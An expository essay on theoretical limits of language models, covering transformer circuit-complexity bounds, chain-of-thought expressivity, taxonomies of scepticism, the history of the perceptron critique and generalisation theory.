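# Theoretical limits on language models, and how much weight scepticism about them deserves

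## What a limit on a language model would have to say

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and then usually train it further to give useful answers. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are built on such models. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) traces doubts about what such programs could ever do back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine could originate nothing and do only what people knew how to order it to do. Later doubters include the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun. Most of their arguments are informal, but a few critics have offered mathematical proofs.

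Language models are now very capable, but unevenly so. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with help from Claude. By his account in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. A month earlier, OpenAI's models had solved at least 372 of the 4,000 open mathematical problems the company gave them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, none met the standard it sets for employees.

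Whether successes like these refute a claimed limit depends on what kind of language model the claim was about. Language models differ greatly in power depending on how they produce text.

### From one pass to many

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes the writing procedure in three steps that fit all the standard designs. First, the model applies a function to the tokens so far, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Next, the softmax formula turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Finally, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

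In nearly all current models the function is a transformer, a neural network with a fixed stack of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe it piece by piece. The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Every layer then does two things. An attention step mixes information between positions, and a small network reworks the vector at each position separately. For attention, the layer computes from each position's vector a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In its simplest form the output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values at that position and the earlier ones,

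$$y_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A position whose key fits the query well gets a large weight. After the last layer, the vector at the final position yields the scores for the next token.

A language model generates each new token by running the text through all its layers once, which is called a single pass. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is, so a longer text gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more stages in which to build one result on another.

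Writing does add rounds of computation. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) gives a small example. Given 3 + (2 − 1) × 5, a model without written steps must produce 8 immediately. A model that can write first may produce 3 + 1 × 5, then 3 + 5, then 8, and then a symbol that marks the end. Each line is easy to work out from the one before. Chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, is text like this that a model writes for itself and reads back before answering. A model that writes a thousand tokens has run a thousand passes in sequence, and later passes can use the results written in earlier ones.

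Writing intermediate tokens makes a transformer much more powerful, at least in theory. Results collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta show that an idealised transformer that may write a number of tokens polynomial in the length of its input can decide exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can decide in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and computer scientists use it as the formal stand-in for "feasible". Without the intermediate tokens, the transformer can decide only problems in a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that even a small increase in the number of permitted steps strictly enlarges the set of problems a transformer can decide. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that even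 a single artificial neuron gains the power of polynomial-size circuits when it rereads its own output, provided that the designer may choose a different neuron for each input length.

All of these results concern what a network could compute with some setting of its internal numbers, not whether training finds that setting. A newer kind of training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, has made a difference here. The model attempts a problem, the program accepts or rejects the result, and training makes the patterns behind accepted attempts more likely. The training signal no longer has to come from text that a person wrote.

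Such training changes what a model writes but not the depth of a single pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that on certain tasks any transformer, however it was trained, falls back to guessing once its reasoning is replaced with text that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content. The paper also reports that erasing the written reasoning of openly available models lowered their accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This experiment is weaker evidence than the proof, because nobody knows how well a single pass could do on those problems in principle, and a model trained to reason at length may be bad at answering without it. Still, testing only the first token of these models' answers would have badly underestimated their abilities.

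### Three machines with one name

A bare network makes one pass, but the same network makes thousands or millions when it writes at length. Engineers can build a system around either one, in which other software runs the code the model writes, looks things up, or sends many copies of the model to work on parts of a job. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. People ordinarily say "the model" did this.

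A bound on what a network can compute in one pass may not hold for a system that lets the network write out intermediate steps or run code. For example, a network that cannot multiply two 500-digit numbers in one pass may still manage it by writing out the rows of long multiplication. If it can write a line of code and have a computer run it, the task is trivial. The bound on a single pass is still true, but a user of the system would not notice it.

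A model that writes ninety-nine faulty proofs for every sound one can also be part of a system that delivers only sound ones, if a proof checker discards the rest. Proof checkers such as Lean are programs that verify every inference in a proof written in a formal language. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read carefully in a day, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. None of this required trust in Claude. A checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means,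 which is why the volunteers compared it so carefully with the vetted version.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) prove that the middle case, the network that only writes, can run any algorithm. They began with a universal Turing machine, a simple abstract device that can imitate every other computer, and translated it into 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two at the end. They then searched for an instruction that made one of Meta's Llama 4 models apply every rule correctly with the randomness switched off. Applying the rules repeatedly imitates the universal machine, so the model can imitate it too. They conclude that critics cannot attribute the failures they report to any inherent computational limit of language models.

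That is right in one narrow sense of "inherent". The proof assumes a string of unlimited length and an outer loop that moves the model along it, and it does not establish how long a useful computation would take. The same paper shows that untrained networks with random settings are also universal, given a suitable encoding of the symbols. These networks cannot answer a question in English, so universality has little to do with usefulness. Universality means that no computable task is permanently out of reach for a model with a string of unlimited length, but limits of time, data and reliability remain.

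### The parts of a bound

A bound is a proved statement that no system of a defined kind can do a defined task, or do it better than a stated level. For example, if one player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and another may ask nine yes-or-no questions, no strategy guarantees that the second player will find the number. Nine answers form at most 2⁹ = 512 patterns, so at least two of the thousand numbers must produce the same pattern, and the guesser cannot tell them apart.

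The limit depends on every part of that statement. The class of systems is guessers with nine yes-or-no questions. If they could ask which of three ranges holds the number, seven questions would be enough, since 3⁷ is 2,187. The task is to name the exact number, which is much harder than naming it to within ten. The success criterion is a guarantee. If the friend picks at random, nine questions are enough to win 51.2% of the time. The guarantee must also hold in the worst case, when the friend picks a number that defeats the guesser's strategy. In the average case, a guesser can do better than 51.2% by asking about popular numbers first, because people favour numbers such as 7 and 777.

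The game needs no unproven assumption, but many results about language models do. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* gives a clear example. Suppose a model writes text, a test accepts or rejects it, and both run in polynomial time. We want a new model that can write all of the first model's texts that pass the test, and no others. The paper proves that if P ≠ NP, then for some pairs of model and test, no polynomial-time model can do this. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time but cannot find one in polynomial time. Nearly all computer scientists believe it, but nobody has proved it. A bound that depends on an unproven assumption like this is called a conditional bound.

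The theorem is sound, but it covers only a model that must get each token right as it goes. It doesn't cover a short program that runs the original model, applies the test, discards any output that fails and tries again. Everything that program delivers is exactly right, though the wait may be very long. The theorem also doesn't rule out a new model that comes close.

Some bounds cover such a wide class of systems that they reveal little about language models in particular. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem about the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Any program that answers yes or no to every such question must be wrong on infinitely many of them. This follows from a 1936 result of Alan Turing's and applies to a chess engine or a spreadsheet as much as to a transformer, so it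 gives no reason to expect another kind of software to do better.

The difference between the worst case and the average case is just as easy to miss. He and colleagues use it to sort inherently serial tasks into three grades. In the weakest grade, no machine of fixed depth, such as a language model making a single pass, solves every instance, but one may still solve all but a vanishing share of them. In the two stronger grades, every such machine fails on at least some fixed share of inputs, or does no better than guessing. Only these two grades imply failures that a user would meet with any frequency. Even then, the results hold only for sufficiently long inputs, and for a network with many layers that length may exceed anything people type.

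### Guerzhoy's classification

Guerzhoy works out what the best-known arguments against language models would claim if stated in terms of the theory of computation, and finds five types. All of them concern "human-level language generation", which might mean text that experts cannot tell from a person's in any setting.

1. No computer can do it, because the task is uncomputable. The physicist Roger Penrose argued along these lines about AI in general, from Gödel's theorems on statements that a formal system can neither prove nor refute.
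2. A computer could do it in principle, but the time required is out of reach. Fodor held that human thought requires solving the "frame problem", roughly that of working out which facts a change leaves alone, and the general problem is intractable.
3. It is computable in reasonable time, but a model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data. LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world belongs here on Guerzhoy's reading, since a large enough network could presumably hold a world model and the doubt is whether text alone would instil one.
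4. The network cannot represent what the task needs. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, a phrase that Guerzhoy takes as a comparison with n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers.
5. The question rests on a category error, because producing language as people do is not a computational process at all. Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

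Guerzhoy further divides the first two types by whether the critic claims that the task *is* out of reach or only that it *may be*. The stronger claim needs a proof, but the weaker claim is a conjecture, so the lack of a proof is not an objection to it.

Classifying an argument takes interpretation, and one slogan can fit several categories. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that some readings of Bender's phrase are false and others still hold, and that the dispute continues because nobody defined it. Guerzhoy's own classification also depends partly on his choices. He finds that a surprisingly large number of the arguments come down to learnability, including some that seem to be about something stronger. But many of them fall there because of a rule he adopts. When a critic claims that models do not contain some mechanism, he counts the claim as one about learning, because sufficiently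 large neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. That is reasonable for a network that can grow or write out intermediate steps. A network of fixed depth that can do neither may be unable to represent some functions as its inputs get longer, and the results in Kolaitis and Sengupta address this problem. Guerzhoy's finding is best read as saying that a critic who allows the model to write out intermediate steps must then show a limit on what it can learn.

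His other main finding, that even the arguments that can be made precise are far from proof, is harder to dispute. Some need definitions that the science of human cognition can't yet supply, and the rest rely on theorems about the worst case, which people don't solve either. He thinks the one purported proof among his main case studies establishes something other than its headline claim.

Guerzhoy also questions the use of P ≠ NP in this setting. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that speak. If P ≠ NP implies that producing such creatures is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he finds it easier to doubt the conjecture. These are not the only possibilities, because intractability describes how the computation required grows with the size of a problem, and evolution had to solve only one instance of one size, with a planet and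 billions of years to do it in. That computation could have been feasible for the Earth and still be infeasible for a data centre. The argument does establish that a critic who believes the mind is physical needs some explanation of how nature produced it.

### Impossibility, forecast and suspended judgement

Whatever their reasons, critics also differ in how much they claim. Some make an impossibility claim, that systems of a specified kind can never do a specified thing. Some forecast failure, saying that a line of development will probably not reach a specified ability by a specified time. Others suspend judgement because they think too little is known to be confident either way.

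Suppose that in January 2026 someone had asked three sceptics whether a language model would help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The first says that no language model ever could, the second puts the chance at 2% before the end of the year, and the third declines to give a confident answer. Alpöge's proof refutes the first sceptic's claim if it covered a model working with a mathematician and a proof checker, but not if it covered only a single pass of the model. The second sceptic looks bad, but this result alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do happen. Judging the forecaster's percentages would require a record of many forecasts. The third sceptic said nothing false, and can fairly be criticised only if the evidence available in January already supported a firmer view.

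The three positions also need different support. An impossibility claim needs a bound, or an argument nearly as strong, about the right class of systems. A forecast of failure needs no theory of limits and can rest on trends, costs or past disappointments. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's remark that no physical law caps language models therefore counts against an impossibility claim but has almost no bearing on a forecast. Suspended judgement needs a reason to think the evidence is thin. Writers do not always stick to one position. Guerzhoy points to arguments that appear to describe a temporary weakness of current models but would, if correct, establish a fundamental limit that nobody has proved. "It would take more text than exists" can be an estimate about the next few years or a theorem about learning.

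## Perceptrons and learning theory, two earlier limits that were read too broadly

Long before language models, researchers twice thought that sound mathematics about neural networks ruled out things that later worked. In the 1960s the mathematics was about what a very simple network can compute, and later it was about how many examples a large network needs in order to learn.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

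The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron in the late 1950s. It was one of the first neural networks that learned from examples. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Training changes the weights when the output is wrong. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about which patterns such machines can recognise.

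A single unit cannot compute exclusive-or, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and constant $b$, the unit would have to satisfy four inequalities, one for each possible input:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad b<0\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1+b\ge 0\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2+b\ge 0\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1+w_2+b<0
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1+w_2+2b\ge 0$, so $w_1+w_2+b\ge -b$. The top line makes $-b$ positive, which contradicts the bottom line. No weights satisfy all four lines, so no training method can find them. But one extra unit solves the problem. If that unit's output $h$ is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise, then $x_1+x_2-2h$ is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match.

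Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of active inputs is odd. Rosenblatt's machines had a layer of intermediate units with fixed connections, and training adjusted only the weights from those units to the output. Minsky and Papert therefore worked out how much of the input an intermediate unit must connect to. *reading perceptron book*, a guide to the book's mathematics, gives their result that computing parity requires at least one unit connected to every input. Rosenblatt's Mark I machine had 400 light sensors, and each intermediate unit could connect to at most 40 of them, so the machine could not compute the parity of all 400.

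To prove this, suppose a machine computes parity with units that each see at most $k$ of the $n$ inputs. Parity stays the same when inputs swap places, so we can average the machine over all rearrangements of its inputs, and the averaged machine still gives the right answers. Its total depends only on the number $t$ of active inputs and is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k$. That polynomial must be negative at $t=0$, non-negative at $t=1$, negative at $t=2$, and so on up to $t=n$. A polynomial that switches sign $n$ times has degree at least $n$, so $k$ must be at least $n$.

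The theorem depends on restricting which inputs each unit receives. If every intermediate unit can receive all $n$ inputs, $n$ units are enough to compute parity. The first unit fires when at least one input is active, the second when at least two are, and so on, and their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The total is 1 for an odd number of active inputs and 0 for an even number. Minsky and Papert restricted the units because they wanted to know which global properties a machine can compute by combining local evidence, and a unit connected to every input is not local.

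They proved a similar result about connectedness, the task of telling whether a figure is in one piece. The number of inputs that some unit must receive grows at least as fast as the cube root of the size of the picture, so no fixed limit on that number works for pictures of every size. Yet the book describes a tiny serial program that does the task by moving around the picture, storing only two positions. A machine that can take many steps in sequence can thus easily do a task that is hard for one that does everything in parallel. Similarly, some tasks that are hard for a language model in a single pass become easy when it can write out intermediate steps.

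### What they only conjectured

None of these theorems covered networks that learn the weights of several layers. Researchers already knew that such networks could compute more, but nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over to many layers, and that their "intuitive judgement" was "that the extension is sterile". They called confirming or rejecting that judgement an important research problem, and acknowledged that someone might find a powerful theorem about learning in such machines.

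Guerzhoy separates a narrow and a broad reading of Minsky and Papert's argument in *Perceptrons*. The book proves the narrow one, that single-layer perceptrons cannot represent certain functions. It contains no proof of the broad one, that even perceptron-like systems with many layers cannot feasibly represent complex functions at the sizes available.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block, a mathematician at Cornell, made much the same complaint in 1970. He argued that Minsky and Papert had treated the simple machine as the finished structure, while perceptron researchers regarded it as a first step. He also pointed out that people can't tell at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd or even, so a model of human perception need not be able to either. His defence of larger networks was weaker, because he could say only that their potential was mostly unexplored.

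In the 1980s researchers showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, discusses a small network from that period that learned exclusive-or after 2,232 training cycles. He wondered whether to be more impressed that it learned at all or that it learned so slowly, and he still thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated. Developers now use backpropagation to train transformers, which have many layers, even though the method came with no general guarantee of finding the best weights. Training them therefore did not require the theorem that Minsky and Papert had found missing.

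### Whether the book stopped the research

Minsky himself encouraged the popular story that *Perceptrons* killed neural network research for more than a decade. In 1981 he told an interviewer that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks throughout the period, remembered Minsky and Papert's hostility as damaging. Papert admitted to some hostility and to believing that misguided applications of networks wasted money and effort. But he maintained that other people had taken the book as proof that networks were universally bad, although more than half of it described surprising things that perceptrons can do.

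The dates support historians who think the book completed a decline that had already begun. The neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money and ideas around 1966 and turned to a robot controlled by conventional programs. Bernard Widrow, who led another early project at Stanford, had moved on to antennas and telephone lines. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which funded Rosenblatt, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to get more funding well before the book came out. All of these groups had found for themselves that they could not train more than one layer, and this had discouraged them.

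There was also no general collapse of AI for the book to have caused. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* reports that membership of the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Most prestige and large grants went to researchers who programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules. The book probably did its harm later, by giving people who had already left neural networks, or had never tried them, a mathematical-looking reason not to reconsider.

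### Why large networks had no guarantee

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it from examples. Statistical learning theory studies when learning succeeds, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out its classical form. A learner receives examples drawn independently from one fixed source, such as labelled photographs, and picks a rule that fits them. The generalisation gap is the difference between the rule's error rate on those examples and its error rate on new ones from the same source. If the learner can choose from a huge number of rules, some rule will fit the examples by accident, and its low error on them will not be evidence that it works on new ones.

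The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of points that, in some arrangement, the rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might divide a flat surface with a straight line and answer "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. Three points that do not lie in a row have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and each has a line that produces it. No four points allow all sixteen. At the corners of a square, for instance, no line produces the exclusive-or labelling, which gives "yes" to one diagonal pair and "no" to the other. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three.

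If the VC dimension is $d$ and there are $n$ examples, then with high probability the generalisation gap of every rule in the stock is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out a constant factor and a small term for the confidence level. With $d=1{,}000$ and a million examples, this comes to about 0.03, so the error rate on new examples should be within about three percentage points of the rate already observed. That is a useful guarantee, and it holds whatever the source of the data.

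A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. Suppose a network has $10^9$ weights, $d$ is about the same, and the network is trained on $10^6$ examples. The bound is then $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 32. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 32 on the difference between two of them is uninformative. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take $10^{11}$ examples. Language models are often trained on more tokens than they have weights, but tokens can't be counted as examples here, because the bound assumes independent draws and neighbouring tokens in a document are not independent.

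The practical lesson of the classical theory, which Sterkenburg and colleagues express as a norm, is that a learning algorithm must use a simple class of models to have a probabilistic guarantee of good generalisation. The norm is correct, but an algorithm without that guarantee may still generalise well. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár described how people in the field had nevertheless taken the lack of a guarantee to mean that an algorithm could not work.

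The inference fails because an upper bound of 32 allows a gap of zero as well as a gap of 0.9. Proving that the network will fail would take a lower bound on its error for the kind of data it will actually receive. The no-free-lunch theorem gives lower bounds, but only for some possible source of data, which need not resemble photographs or English.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) produced both a small gap and a huge one with the same network. They trained it on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network, a small version of Google's Inception design, had 1,649,402 adjustable parameters, about 33 for every training image. With these numbers, the formula above gives a bound of about 5.7, which is already vacuous.

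They first trained the network on the true labels, without any of the usual measures against overfitting. It classified every training image correctly and 85.75% of new ones. Then they replaced the training labels with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck, and trained the same design again with the same settings. It again matched every training label, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it scored 9.78%, about what guessing among ten categories would achieve.

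The gap was thus 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones, although the architecture, the number of parameters and the training method were identical. A bound that depends only on those three things must be at least 90 points, so it cannot explain the much smaller gap with the true labels. The same problem affects Rademacher complexity, a newer measure of flexibility based on how well a class of models can match labels chosen by coin toss. These networks match them almost perfectly, so the measure is near its maximum and the resulting bound is trivial. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey, also finds the measure too weak in most cases to describe how deep networks behave.

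In classical theory, a learner can safely use a very flexible class of models if it accepts a worse fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler model. Many standard techniques penalise complexity for this reason. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such techniques explained the success of deep networks. Training on randomly cropped images and penalising large weights raised a network's accuracy on new images from 85.75% to 89.05%, so most of its ability to generalise did not depend on them. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of images, a network trained with such techniques still reached about 90% accuracy on random training labels.

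These results are consistent with the classical theorems. When trained on random labels, the network did no better than chance on new images, which is the failure that classical theory warns about. The experiment showed that this danger depends on the data as well as the network, so the number of parameters alone cannot predict whether a network will work on new data.

### What later theory has repaired

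The old textbook picture had test error falling as a model grows and then rising again as it starts to fit noise. Researchers have since found that the error often falls a second time if the model keeps growing, a pattern called double descent. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose it has 100 noisy examples and $d$ independent random features, each with its own weight, and suppose that when several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. The noise in the examples then adds the following amounts to the expected squared error on new ones, as multiples of the noise's own variance:

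| Number of features | Error added by noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

Near 100 features, the model has barely enough freedom to fit every example, so it needs extreme weights. With 1,000 features, it can spread the adjustments over many small weights, and the noise does little damage. The classical warning is correct to the left of the peak but wrong when extended to models far beyond it.

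Other researchers have obtained bounds that are not vacuous, by measuring how far a trained network can be compressed instead of how many parameters it has. There are at most $2^L$ models that a computer can store in $L$ bits under a format fixed in advance. Applying a standard probability inequality to each of them and adding up the chances of failure shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate of any such model on new examples exceeds its rate on the training examples by at most

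$$\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a million training examples, a model with a billion 16-bit parameters has a useless bound of about 74. If the trained network compresses to 100,000 bits, the bound falls to 0.19 at 95% confidence. Researchers have used compression this way to get informative bounds for language models with hundreds of millions of parameters. The guarantee covers the compressed model, which usually predicts less well than the original. It applies to new text from the same source as the training data, but not to a new kind of task.

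A compression bound also does not explain why training would produce a compressible network. A common answer is that training favours simple solutions among the many that fit the data perfectly. Zhang and colleagues had already pointed out that for linear models the usual training method leads to solutions with small weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this answer appeals to the classical theory but is not supported by its theorems. The classical results connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the newer accounts call an individual model simple because, say, its weights are small. There is no proof that such a model will do well on new data.

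The linear example supports them. If the true pattern is spread evenly over all 1,000 features, the solution with the smallest weights captures on average only a tenth of it from 100 examples, however well it suppresses the noise. Small weights help when the pattern lies mostly in directions that the examples already reveal. Photographs and human language seem to have some of this structure, but when Sterkenburg and colleagues wrote in August 2026, the appeal to simplicity still rested on that assumption rather than on a theorem.

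## What a transformer cannot compute in a single pass

The theorems about transformers are more like Minsky and Papert's than like those of learning theory. They limit what a network can compute whatever its weights, so better training cannot overcome them. Most of them compare a single pass through the network with a Boolean circuit.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns some bits into one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of stages that must run in sequence. Each circuit takes a fixed number of input bits $n$, so handling every input length requires a family of circuits, one for each $n$.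 Complexity theorists sort problems by how fast the size and depth must grow with $n$.

Three classes matter here. All of them allow only polynomial size.

| Class | Gates | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | AND and OR with any number of inputs, NOT | constant |
| TC⁰ | the same, plus threshold gates | constant |
| NC¹ | AND and OR with two inputs, NOT | proportional to $\log n$ |

A threshold gate outputs 1 when at least $k$ of its inputs are 1. A majority gate is a threshold gate where $k$ is just over half the number of inputs. Using only majority gates would give the same complexity class.

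NC¹ contains TC⁰, which contains AC⁰. TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰ because its threshold gates can compute parity, much as a perceptron can when its units receive every input. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits cannot compute parity. Nobody knows whether NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰.

On longer inputs a constant-depth family grows as a transformer does, wider but no deeper.

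### From Hahn's theorem to TC⁰

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) gave the first explicit limits. Its strongest results concern hard attention, in which each position copies the value from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted average. Hahn proved that no transformer of this kind can compute parity for inputs of every length, or check whether a string of brackets is balanced.

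Hahn's proof shows that someone who knows the network can fix a small share of the input bits, say a tenth, so that they score highly with the attention heads of the first layer. (A layer usually runs several attention steps in parallel, each called a head.) The heads then attend to almost none of the other bits. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an output that depends on at most $c$ of the unfixed bits, where $c$ does not depend on the input's length. In a long enough input, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity, so the network must be wrong either before or after the flip. The method fails on tasks where a few bits can determine the answer. For example, a hard-attention transformer can easily check that a string contains only ones, because one head can attend to a zero if there is one.

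This argument does not apply to ordinary transformers, because they can average. If a head gives every position the same weight, its output is the share of ones in the input, and comparing that share with one half computes majority. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) notes that hard-attention transformers that can attend to both earlier and later positions stay inside AC⁰ and cannot compute majority. For ordinary attention, Hahn showed only that the network's confidence on tasks like parity falls towards chance as strings get longer. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) then showed that a transformer can compute parity, by constructing one that does so with perfect accuracy. They restored its confidence with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales each vector.

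The limit that has lasted comes from Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022). They assumed that every number inside the network has at most about $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens. That is enough to write down a position in the text; a million positions need 20 bits. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits whatever the length, so for very long inputs the assumption allows more precision than they have. Under this assumption, they proved that a TC⁰ circuit family can do everything a transformer does in one pass.

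1. Whatever the network does at one position, it does to a fixed handful of numbers. Suppose they have $3\log_2 n$ bits between them. Those bits can take only $2^{3\log_2 n}=n^3$ values, so a circuit can contain a table of all the answers, with one AND gate to recognise each row. The table has polynomial size and constant depth.
2. Attention also has to add up $n$ numbers. For single bits this is counting, which threshold gates do in one stage. Longer numbers take a few more stages, and the number of stages doesn't depend on $n$.
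3. The circuit repeats these parts for every position, which multiplies its size by $n$, and for every layer, which multiplies its depth by a constant.

They also showed that a program with very little memory can construct the circuit for each $n$. Without that condition, a circuit family can have built-in answers that no computer could work out, so comparisons with ordinary algorithms no longer hold.

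If TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no such transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations exactly or decide whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal attached two conditions that later retellings often drop. The result concerns inputs that are long enough, and it does not cover a model that reads its own previous output. They also speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallelism makes training on enormous amounts of text affordable, so on this view the property that allows training at that scale also limits what the model can compute.

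Some limits do not depend on any unproven conjecture. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) considers functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in a string. A string of 100 symbols has 96,560,646 possible sets of counts, and a function can assign yes or no to each independently. The VC dimension of this family, a learning-theory measure of flexibility, grows as the fifth power of the string's length. The VC dimension of a fixed-size transformer grows more slowly, so the transformer cannot compute some of these functions. But the argument does not identify any particular one, and nearly all the functions it covers are arbitrary tables that nobody would want to compute.

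### Five objects and a list of swaps

A more natural example is a shell game. Objects A to E start in slots 1 to 5, and the model is given a list of swaps, such as slots 1 and 2, then slots 2 and 5. The task is to work out which object ends up in slot 1. Each swap is easy to follow, but their order matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough.

A circuit of logarithmic depth can find the answer with a tree. It combines neighbouring pairs of swaps into single rearrangements, then combines neighbouring pairs of those, and continues until one is left. A thousand swaps take ten rounds. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so each combination is a lookup in a 120 × 120 table. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses this tree to place a similar task, tracing lines that cross one another, in NC¹.

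In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the shell game is also as hard as anything in NC¹. His trick makes a list of moves compute a logical AND. It uses two rearrangements, $\sigma$ and $\tau$, that each move all five objects round in a cycle. For a suitable pair, performing $\sigma$, then $\tau$, then undoing $\sigma$, then undoing $\tau$ also moves all five objects round in a cycle. Suppose $\sigma$ and its undoing are performed only if statement $a$ is true, and $\tau$ and its undoing only if $b$ is true. Then the objects end up rearranged only if both statements are true, because otherwise the moves cancel. Since the result is another five-object cycle, it can serve as the $\sigma$ or $\tau$ of a longer list, and each level of nesting makes the list four times as long. A circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $4^{\log_2 n}=n^2$ moves.

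If TC⁰ circuit families could track five objects through lists of swaps of every length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied can do this in one pass.

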